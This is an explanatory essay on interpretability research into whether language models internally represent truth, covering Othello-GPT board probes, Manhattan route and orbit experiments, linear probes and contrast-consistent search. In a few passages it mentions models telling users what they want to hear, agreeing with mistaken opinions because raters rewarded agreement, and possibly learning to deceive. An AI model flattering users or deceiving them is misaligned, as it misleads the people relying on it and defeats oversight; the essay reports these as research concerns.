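# Whether Humans Can Understand AI Systems That Model What Is True, and How Soon After They Are Built

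## What it means to understand a model that represents what is true

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers set up a training process that produces the billions of numbers the model uses to choose each piece, rather than writing the rules for that choice themselves. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what those numbers compute. A model trained on a vast amount of text may have internal states that differ depending on whether a statement is true. Researchers want to know whether people can find these states, read them and explain how the model uses them. They also want to know how soon people can do this, because an explanation that comes after a model has gone out of use is too late to guide anyone who relied on it.

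Whether people can understand such a model has no single yes or no answer, because "understand" can mean several things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Someone can have that ability for one behaviour and lack it for another. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct breakdown into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells, and none of these levels is uniquely the real mechanism; which one matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description".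 A useful answer therefore has to specify which part of the model people understand, in how much detail, for what purpose and at what date.

### How training produces a model

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how researchers train a language model. They first give random values to the network's parameters, the numbers that describe its internal connections, because nobody knows how to choose good values in advance. At this point the network can do nothing useful. The network then predicts the next word of a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times.

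In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the result of pre-training, the first phase of training, with the prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. In the second phase, fine-tuning, people typically rate the model's answers, and further adjustments favour the kind of answer they rated highly. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that fine-tuning makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is one reason not to take a model's output as a report of its internal state.

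Nobody ever types in a fact about New Orleans or a rule for using it. In ordinary software, Amodei notes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a video-game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it used one word rather than another. Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares the developer to someone growing a plant, who controls the water, the light and the trellis but not the exact shape that results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that developers specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

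Developers can inspect every number in a language model and still not understand how it works. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain why using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical system that carries out the procedure. Engineers know a language model's hardware down to its logic gates. They also know the code, which is a series of matrix multiplications, and they chose the training objective. They don't know the middle level, the procedure that the trained parameters carry out.

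A model's training objective does not reveal the procedure the model uses to meet it. A language model trained to predict words might come to represent what is true because doing so helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point in reply to some sceptics, who argue that a language model cannot track truth because all it does is predict words. They answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth in some domains because it helped them do that. This argument shows only that a model could represent truth, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does.

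### Neurons, layers and directions

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and then represents as the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Modern language models use a 2017 design called the transformer, in which each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, moves information between word positions. For example, the list for "bat" may initially represent both the animal and the sports equipment, and if "baseball" appeared earlier, attention can remove the animal meaning. The second operation uses a small network, the multilayer perceptron, to transform the list at each position separately. Each unit in this network, called a neuron,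 computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple rule, such as turning negative results into zero.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer while processing one piece of input. The most important list for what follows is the residual stream, a running list at each word position that every layer reads and adds to. If h₀ is the list with which a token starts, and a and m are what attention and the perceptron add at each layer, then after n layers the list is

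hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

leaving aside a rescaling step. Barez and colleagues stress the usefulness of this sum: it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of separate components.

Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and several thousand specify a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, called the activation space. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each number. Suppose a toy network has two numbers per position, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "this text is about food". An activation of (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, a strong reading. An activation of (4, −3) gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0, although its numbers are just as large if you ignore the minus sign.

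A feature is a property that a network represents, and researchers usually look for features as directions. Single neurons would be easier to work with, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated to the observer. This may be because networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, a hypothesis known as superposition. Barez and colleagues regard the view that features are straight directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

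Researchers can also change an activation by adding a multiple of some direction to it, or by replacing it with values recorded from another prompt. They then run the remaining layers and observe the output. This tests whether an internal state causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it.

### When an internal state represents truth

Williams and colleagues describe a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so drive suitable behaviour. They distinguish the vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from the content, which is what the vehicle stands for. A researcher can find a vehicle and still misidentify its content, particularly when a model's concepts do not match human ones.

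Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and whose tag the model uses to determine its output. Researchers often look for this tag with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations to predict a property such as whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for the state that a probe finds, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

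The first requirement is accuracy. On settled matters that the model had every chance to learn, the state should usually match the facts, for example by marking "Paris is the capital of France" as true. "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" would not work as a test item because nobody can grade the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy rather than reasonableness for practical reasons. Reasonableness is harder to test, and true beliefs would explain why a model performs well. A reasonableness standard would, however, allow for a model whose makers fed it falsehoods, which might draw sound conclusions from bad evidence.

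Coherence means that the tags are consistent with one another. If a model tags "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also tag "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the denial of either as false. Researchers can check this even when they do not know the answer. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd, and a model's tags should be consistent with that.

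Uniformity requires that one method of reading a model work across subjects. A direction that separates true from false statements about the sizes of numbers, but fails on the locations of cities, would not meet this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein have the human reader in mind here as much as the model. A model could track truth with a different code for every topic, but people would then have no practical way to read it on a topic they had not already studied. Herrmann and Levinstein expect better tools to widen what counts as uniform.

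The last requirement is that the model uses its representation of what is true, because an internal state could vary with truth as a by-product, without affecting anything downstream. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the state guided the answer.

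No single requirement is enough. On any list of well-established facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners, and a probe may have picked up one of those instead. Requiring coherence does not rule them out either, because the statements true in some imaginary world are also consistent with one another. Evidence of use helps, but use is hard to test in general because researchers rarely know the whole procedure in which the state is supposed to play a part. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) has since adopted all four requirements as a test for actual models. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only whether it is fruitful to treat a state as playing the role of a belief, which leaves open whether a model has beliefs in the full human sense.

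A truth representation in this sense is narrower than a world model. A world model is internal structure that represents how things are and how they change, and that the network uses across many tasks. A network might have something like a map of a city without having anything that marks sentences about the city as true.

### Represented, stated and true

What a model represents as true, what it states and what is true can differ in any combination. A model whose training text predates an election may represent the former mayor as the current one and name her when asked. Its statement then matches its internal state, but both are wrong. If the same model is asked for a speech by a believer in a flat Earth, it will write falsehoods, though its internal state may still mark them as false. It may also agree with a user's mistaken opinion because human raters rewarded agreement. And a model can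 produce a true sentence by completing a familiar phrase, without any internal state that tracks whether the phrase is true.

A successful probe shows what a model treats as true, and people still need outside evidence to learn whether the model is right. Researchers validate their probes on settled facts, where what the model treats as true should match the world, but the interesting readings concern open questions, where nobody can check for a match. Herrmann and Levinstein also observe that accurate beliefs serve a system that aims to deceive just as well as one that aims to inform. Finding a good truth representation in a model is therefore no evidence that its statements are honest, though it gives people something to compare those statements with.

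### Four grades of understanding

An account of a model can support a label, a reading, a prediction or a guarantee. These make four grades.

1. Naming a part. A car mechanic lifts the bonnet and points to the alternator. The counterpart in a model is the finding that a certain neuron or direction responds to text about France. This permits a label. It does not tell anyone what would happen without the part, and the label may be incomplete if the part also responds to text that nobody tried.

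2. Reading the content of one internal state. A physician measures a patient's blood sugar and learns something about this patient at this moment. A researcher who records an activation while a model processes a statement, and determines from it whether the model treats the statement as true, has a reading of the same kind. It can serve as an alarm even if nobody knows what produced the value.

3. Explaining one behaviour by its mechanism. A physician who knows that the patient's pancreas makes too little insulin can predict that an injection will lower the blood sugar. In a model, the explanation is often a circuit, a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. It permits a prediction under intervention: change this part, and the answer will change in that way. The prediction has to hold for new cases as well. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations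 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly ties explanation to understanding that generalises.

4. Accounting for the whole model well enough to rule things out. A chip designer who has the complete design of a circuit block can check that no combination of inputs will put it into a forbidden state. For a language model, the equivalent would be to show that it contains no mechanism for deliberately stating what it represents as false. This permits a guarantee. Tests of behaviour cannot supply one, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, they can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

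A method doesn't have to reach these grades in order. Sharkey and colleagues treat the depth of a description separately from the share of the network it covers, and they describe a case in which wide coverage makes up for shallow description. If researchers could identify every component of a network, rough labels might be enough to show that none has to do with bioweapons. Researchers also sometimes explain a single behaviour in detail and leave the rest of the network unlabelled. The range of inputs they need to explain depends on their purpose. Monitoring for one kind of behaviour may require an account of only a narrow set of tasks, whereas a formal proof has to cover all of them.

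Medicine does a great deal of good with readings and partial explanations, and much of what people want from interpretability is similar. Amodei's stated aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie. Such a scan would be very valuable, but it would not provide the guarantee that a chip designer can give. The later sections report which grade of understanding each method has reached.

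### What counts as soon after building

"Soon after it is built" can refer to the days after training ends, when the model's parameters are final, few outsiders have used it, and its developer is deciding whether to release it. Understanding the model at this stage can still change that decision.

A longer span is the time until a successor replaces the model, typically months. An explanation finished within that time can still help the people who use the model. A later explanation describes a model that most of them no longer use, though it may offer lessons for the next one.

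The longest span covers the years when a kind of system is new. Amodei dates the early era of research into network mechanisms to 2014–2020, when it dealt mainly with image models, and says his own company began this research on language models in 2021. Over this span, the question is how long people need to develop methods for an unfamiliar kind of network. Once the methods exist, researchers can apply them to each new model of that kind, but they have to repeat the measurements because every training run produces different parameters.

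Four grades and three time spans make twelve questions, whose answers may differ. People might read a model's representation of truth within days of training but wait years for an explanation of how the model uses it. The starting point can also shift, because developers sometimes keep adjusting a model after release. Barez and colleagues warn that an evaluation then describes an earlier version of the model, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour may have changed even if the behaviour looks the same.

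## How a trained network comes to model the world, and how completely

A network trained to predict a sequence may come to represent the process that produced it, because some sequences are hard to predict in any other way. In a board game, for example, the legal moves depend on where every piece stands, and there are far too many possible games to store an answer for each. A network that works out the current position from the moves so far can predict legal moves in games that were not in its training data. Predicting text may have a similar effect on a larger scale. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predicting sufficiently varied text may lead a language model to learn a mixture of predictive models, including models of actions and their consequences.

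Good prediction does not always require a model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is already full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it contains no information about the board. Researchers therefore have to look inside a network, or test it on something harder than predicting the next step, to find out whether it models its world.

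### Othello-GPT and the hidden board

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked inside a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then switch to the player's colour, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

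Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They wrote each game as a list of the squares played, using 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that hold discs from the start. Unlike AlphaZero, a program whose chess concepts researchers have also studied, Othello-GPT did not have the board or the rules built in, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4.

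On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which rely on a weighted sum of the activations, misread more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with one extra layer of computation misread as few as 1.7%. The same kind of probe misread about a quarter of the squares on an untrained network, so training had put the information in the activations.

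To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then let the network finish its computation. If the network used the board state, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the altered board. Compared with those moves, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

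Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Less than a year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported a much simpler, linear encoding. Its linear probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes that classified pieces as black or white.

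A little algebra explains the gap. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

colour = m × s

A linear probe can read m if the network stores it along a direction. The probe cannot compute colour, which is the product of m and s, because no weighted sum of two varying numbers always equals their product. A probe with an extra layer can approximate the product, which is why Li and colleagues' second kind of probe succeeded.

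Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one.

Anyone who had used only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that Othello-GPT had no proper representation of the board, but the board was readable in terms that the first researchers had not tried. Researchers could find this better description partly because they could check every square against the true position. The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features, which could be matched to the real board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

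### How Othello-GPT computes the board

Reading the board out of the network is the second grade of understanding. Explaining how the network gets from a list of moves to a board is the third, and it has proved harder. A person would replay the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 to replay a game this way.

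*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 training programme run by Nanda, proposes that the network combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. When someone has just played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, one rule pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is wrong if B4 already belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

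The report found similar rules for choosing moves. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. In just three layers, neurons that each favour one move detect 75.2% of these arrangements almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner during the first few turns. According to the report, the whole network is probably a collection of such rules, though a single concise procedure could also be operating alongside them.

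A reader of the report objected that many local checks can still add up to one algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs many small checks, and if a computer ran them all at once, an observer without the source code might see only unrelated rules. On this view, the checks form one algorithm if a short description can generate them all. The objection works well for the 1,036 arrangements, which all follow from one sentence of Othello's rules, but less well for the A4 rule, which is only roughly right and isn't one of the game's rules.

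In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the network such rules explain. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree that uses at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move for each prediction. In layer 5, the trees fit 913 of the 2,048 neurons well, with an R² above 0.7 (1 is a perfect fit). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these neurons with the trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons instead.

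The rules are only part of the mechanism. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that detect one particular arrangement and looked at positions where that arrangement made a move legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% where a different arrangement made the same move legal. The neurons do what their trees describe, but in most positions something else keeps the move's probability from falling that far. Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of a second route. From about the middle of the game, the network often identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changes the predicted moves, so both routes appear to be active.

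### Routes through Manhattan

Othello has a few exact rules, whereas a street map is mostly a long list of particular facts. Vafa and colleagues converted taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of turns between 4,580 intersections and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random routes.

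All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. The first network found the shortest route between new pairs of places in 97% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks' maps were consistent. Two drivers heading for the same destination who reach the same corner by different streets have the same options from there. The researchers gave each network pairs of such routes and checked how often it accepted the same continuations for both. The rate was only 10% for the network trained on shortest routes, 5% for the one trained on altered maps, and 50% for the one trained on random wanderings. When the researchers drew the map implied by the third network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations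 and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional slips could not explain the distortion, because adding random errors to correct directions at the same rate produced a map that looked much more like Manhattan.

The inconsistency led to invalid routes when detours were introduced by replacing some turns with random legal ones. Without detours, 99% of the first network's routes were valid. The share fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The network trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours.

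In Othello, too, the network trained on random games passed the consistency tests, while one trained on games between tournament players failed them. A likely reason is that expert players reach only a small share of the possible positions, and efficient drivers take only a small share of the possible routes, so a network can predict what they do without learning how the rest of the game or map fits together.

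### Orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a stricter test because one short formula governs all the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned the law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

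m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They trained the network further on examples of the force and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its new predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to the right one. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not involve distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses and positions led to the correct law every time.

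This test measures how a network generalises when it learns something new. A poor result suggests that the network does not use Newton's law, but its activations may still contain information about force.

The same researchers found that networks trained on Othello can also learn only part of the board. When they trained networks further to output the whole board, the boards often had wrong squares but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. The networks had learned little more than they needed to predict the next move. Even so, the original training helped with new tasks. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves could then learn to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one starting from scratch.

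Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit result to how coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were represented no more similarly than distant ones, and the network never fully learned which were close together. A linear fit from its token representations to position reached an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could not accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

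Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own networks the raw coordinates and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What these networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but could read force with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law over a short interval. With a longer history, a network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and this predicted more accurately.

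A researcher who looked only for force in the network with the longer history would have missed a compact theory that does not use force. The search for black and white discs in Othello-GPT had a similar problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe works only if someone already knows what to look for. Their result does not show that the network built by Vafa and colleagues contained Kepler's theory, because Liu and colleagues trained different networks on simpler data.

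### Are larger models more coherent?

The networks described so far were small and each learned a single subject, and most of the results date from 2022 to 2025. Early tests of large language models found similar gaps. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people. It solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues for both only 21% of the time. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's path and ten values of the force on it, without saying what the values measured. The models' estimates of the remaining values were mostly poor.

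More capable models have since done better on at least one test of this kind. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gives models a random walk through a hidden arrangement of states, such as a line, and tests whether they can use that arrangement in a new task. Many of the GPT-5 and Gemini models did much better than models with public parameters, especially when the states formed a line, but none solved the task completely. The researchers could not examine these commercial models' activations, so they asked the models to describe the arrangement, which is weaker evidence than the activations would provide.

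In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) ran controlled experiments on networks trained in artificial worlds of states and actions. Each world had a general rule, such as that moving right undoes moving left. A network that has seen "left from 2 leads to 1" should then be able to infer "right from 1 leads to 2". Networks shown every intermediate state during training learned the examples but did no better than chance on the inferences, even when they were larger and used more computation. When Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states, so that the networks had to combine actions internally, accuracy on the inferences rose to an average of 96% for three kinds of rule. Neither method worked for a fourth kind, in which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

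They found a similar effect in language models with between 270 million and 4 billion parameters, which they trained further on family relationships. Models trained on sentences that named each person in a chain ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera") almost never drew the right conclusions about grandparents, while those trained on sentences that left out the middle person were right 73% of the time. For these models, the form of the training data mattered more than their size. The experiments do not show whether this holds for far larger models.

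According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), language models often fail to predict an environment's next state directly when the prediction takes several inferences, and step-by-step reasoning improves their predictions. This complicates the search for a world model in the activations, because the model may do part of its reasoning in the text it writes.

Other recent work disagrees mainly about how much weight to give the failures. *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats language models as a special case of world models and holds that large enough language models can simulate environments in text. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that errors accumulate as these simulations get longer. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), language models attempted invalid actions and lost track of the current state while planning, though the paper warns against generalizing from this.

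The most capable models tested behave more coherently than older or smaller ones on some tests, but they still make errors that a complete model of the situation would prevent. None of these tests covers the strongest models of autumn 2026, and none shows whether better behaviour comes from a more coherent internal model.

### One theory, many rules or a mixture

People would have to understand different things about different networks. For Liu and colleagues' network with the long history, the main thing to learn is a compact theory, that the network fits an ellipse and continues the curve. Someone who knows this can predict what the network will do with an orbit nobody has tested it on, and can expect errors if a planet's path is not an ellipse.

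The Manhattan network trained on shortest routes seems to have no such summary. A real street map would misdescribe it, because anyone using the map would expect the network to handle a detour. An accurate account would have to record which routes the network treats as connected, including connections that do not exist. The orbit network that produced a different law for each sample also seems to have no such summary.

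Othello-GPT's representation of the board is simple enough that people can read it in three categories and change it with a single direction, but the computation behind it involves hundreds of local rules as well as processes that those rules do not capture. Chess gives another reason to expect a mixture of rules and other processes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess network Leela Chess Zero represents future moves and relies on them in some positions, so rules about the current board cannot fully explain how it plays.

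A large language model covers far more subjects than any of these networks and may well have a compact theory for some and a patchwork of rules for others. Where it has a patchwork, researchers can still read individual states and explain individual answers. To guarantee the model will never behave in a certain way, they would also need to account for the rules that apply only in rare situations.

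## Probes that look for truth inside a model

Researchers could check every reading of Othello-GPT's board against the real position. They can't do the same for a large language model, which processes statements on every subject, including many that nobody can yet judge true or false. They still start with the same tool, a probe trained on the model's activations, but then have to work out whether the probe detects truth or something that usually accompanies it.

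### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect hundreds or thousands of statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They run each statement through the model and record the activation at one layer and one word position, often the full stop. They then train the probe to turn the recorded numbers into a probability that the statement is true, without changing the model.

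A linear probe relies on a single direction in activation space. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, calls this "the dumbest possible technique", and the arithmetic is indeed short. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the activations for the true statements, average those for the false ones, and subtract:

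θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Suppose a toy network has two numbers per position. True statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), so the direction from false to true is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new statement produces the activation (2.5, 4). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.5, 3), and the weighted sum is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts this into a probability of 0.73 that the statement is true. The second number is large but has no effect, because its average is the same for true and false statements.

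A more common method, logistic regression, adjusts the direction step by step until it separates the two groups as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark point out that if the network represents another property, such as topic, along a direction that overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe to avoid interference from that property. The probe may then classify very well with a direction that differs from the one the network uses for truth.

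Researchers test a probe on statements held back from training, where guessing would be right half the time. A high score is weak evidence that the probe detects truth if all the statements come from the same collection. In sentences that place cities in countries, for example, a probe could do well by detecting that "Beijing" and "China" often occur together. A harder test is to try the probe on other subjects and sentence forms. Another is to push the model's activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's output changes.

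This kind of training needs labels, and people can only supply them for questions they can already answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, warns that asking the model instead can go wrong when it has learned to deceive, and that even ordinary training on human text rewards the likely continuation over the truthful one. A probe that needed neither labels nor the model's own answers would avoid both problems.

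### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed such a probe. Its method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. It starts by writing out each of a list of yes-or-no questions twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The method uses no labels showing which version is right.

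The researchers run both versions through the model and record an activation for each. The most obvious difference is that one version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To keep the probe from relying on that last word, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from the activation for every "Yes" version, and do the same for "No".

The probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts its direction to make the following penalty as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

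[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term measures consistency. If the "Yes" version has a probability of 0.9, the "No" version should have 0.1. The second term measures confidence and is small only if the probe gives at least one version a probability near zero.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the penalty is 0.05. With only the consistency term, a probe could avoid any penalty by always answering 0.5, since 0.5 = 1 − 0.5. The confidence term raises that probe's penalty to 0.5² = 0.25. With only the confidence term, a probe could avoid any penalty by always answering 0, but the consistency term raises its penalty to (0 − 1)² = 1.

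To answer a question, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives 0.85 in the first example. The penalty does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" would also score 0.05. Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test questions. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the "true" end without labels.

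The tests covered six language models and ten collections of questions, on film reviews, news topics, common sense and other subjects. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of these collections, the probe trained without labels averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one answer over the other. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the other probe missed. On GPT-J, the only one of the six with the same basic design as today's chatbots, the probe trained without labels reached only 61.7%.

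The probe seemed to read something other than the model's output. When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual format may have caused more of the drop than the false answers did. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model represented correct answers while giving wrong ones. Stronger evidence is that a probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other collections, some of which had nothing to do with opinions or products.

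### When a speaker's opinion fits equally well

The penalty in contrast-consistent search never mentions truth. It rewards any property that belongs to exactly one version of each pair. Suppose that every question comes with the opinion of some speaker, and that this speaker denies that cats are mammals. A probe that follows the truth gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No":

[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0

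A probe that follows the speaker gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No":

[0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0

Both probes have a perfect score, and both would keep it over thousands of questions, no matter how often the speaker was wrong. A probe for what most people believe would do equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this happens in practice. When the texts included a character's opinion, the search produced a probe that predicted the opinion instead of the right answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to an unstated assumption. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, their wording, and the method works only if the next most prominent difference is the model's knowledge. A vivid opinion in the text can be more prominent than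 that.

When people know the answers, researchers can label many cases in which the speaker is mistaken, so that a probe that follows the speaker instead of the truth scores badly. They cannot do this for open questions, which were the reason for developing probes that don't need labels.

### Truth directions that carry over

Marks and Tegmark went back to labelled statements and asked whether a direction that separates true from false statements on one subject also does so on another. They used three sizes of LLaMA-2, a model family that Meta released in 2023, and statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They chose easy statements because they wanted to study how the models represent truth, and harder ones would also have tested how much the models know.

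Before training any probes, the researchers looked for where a model might store a statement's truth value. They gave it a few examples marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. Copying the activations at the city's name pushed the answer towards TRUE, as one would expect. So did copying those at the statement's last word and full stop. The model has processed the whole statement by then, and the researchers suspected that it stores the truth value there.

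In the two larger models, probes trained on activations at this position carried over surprisingly well to other topics. Probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common except that statements about them can be true or false.

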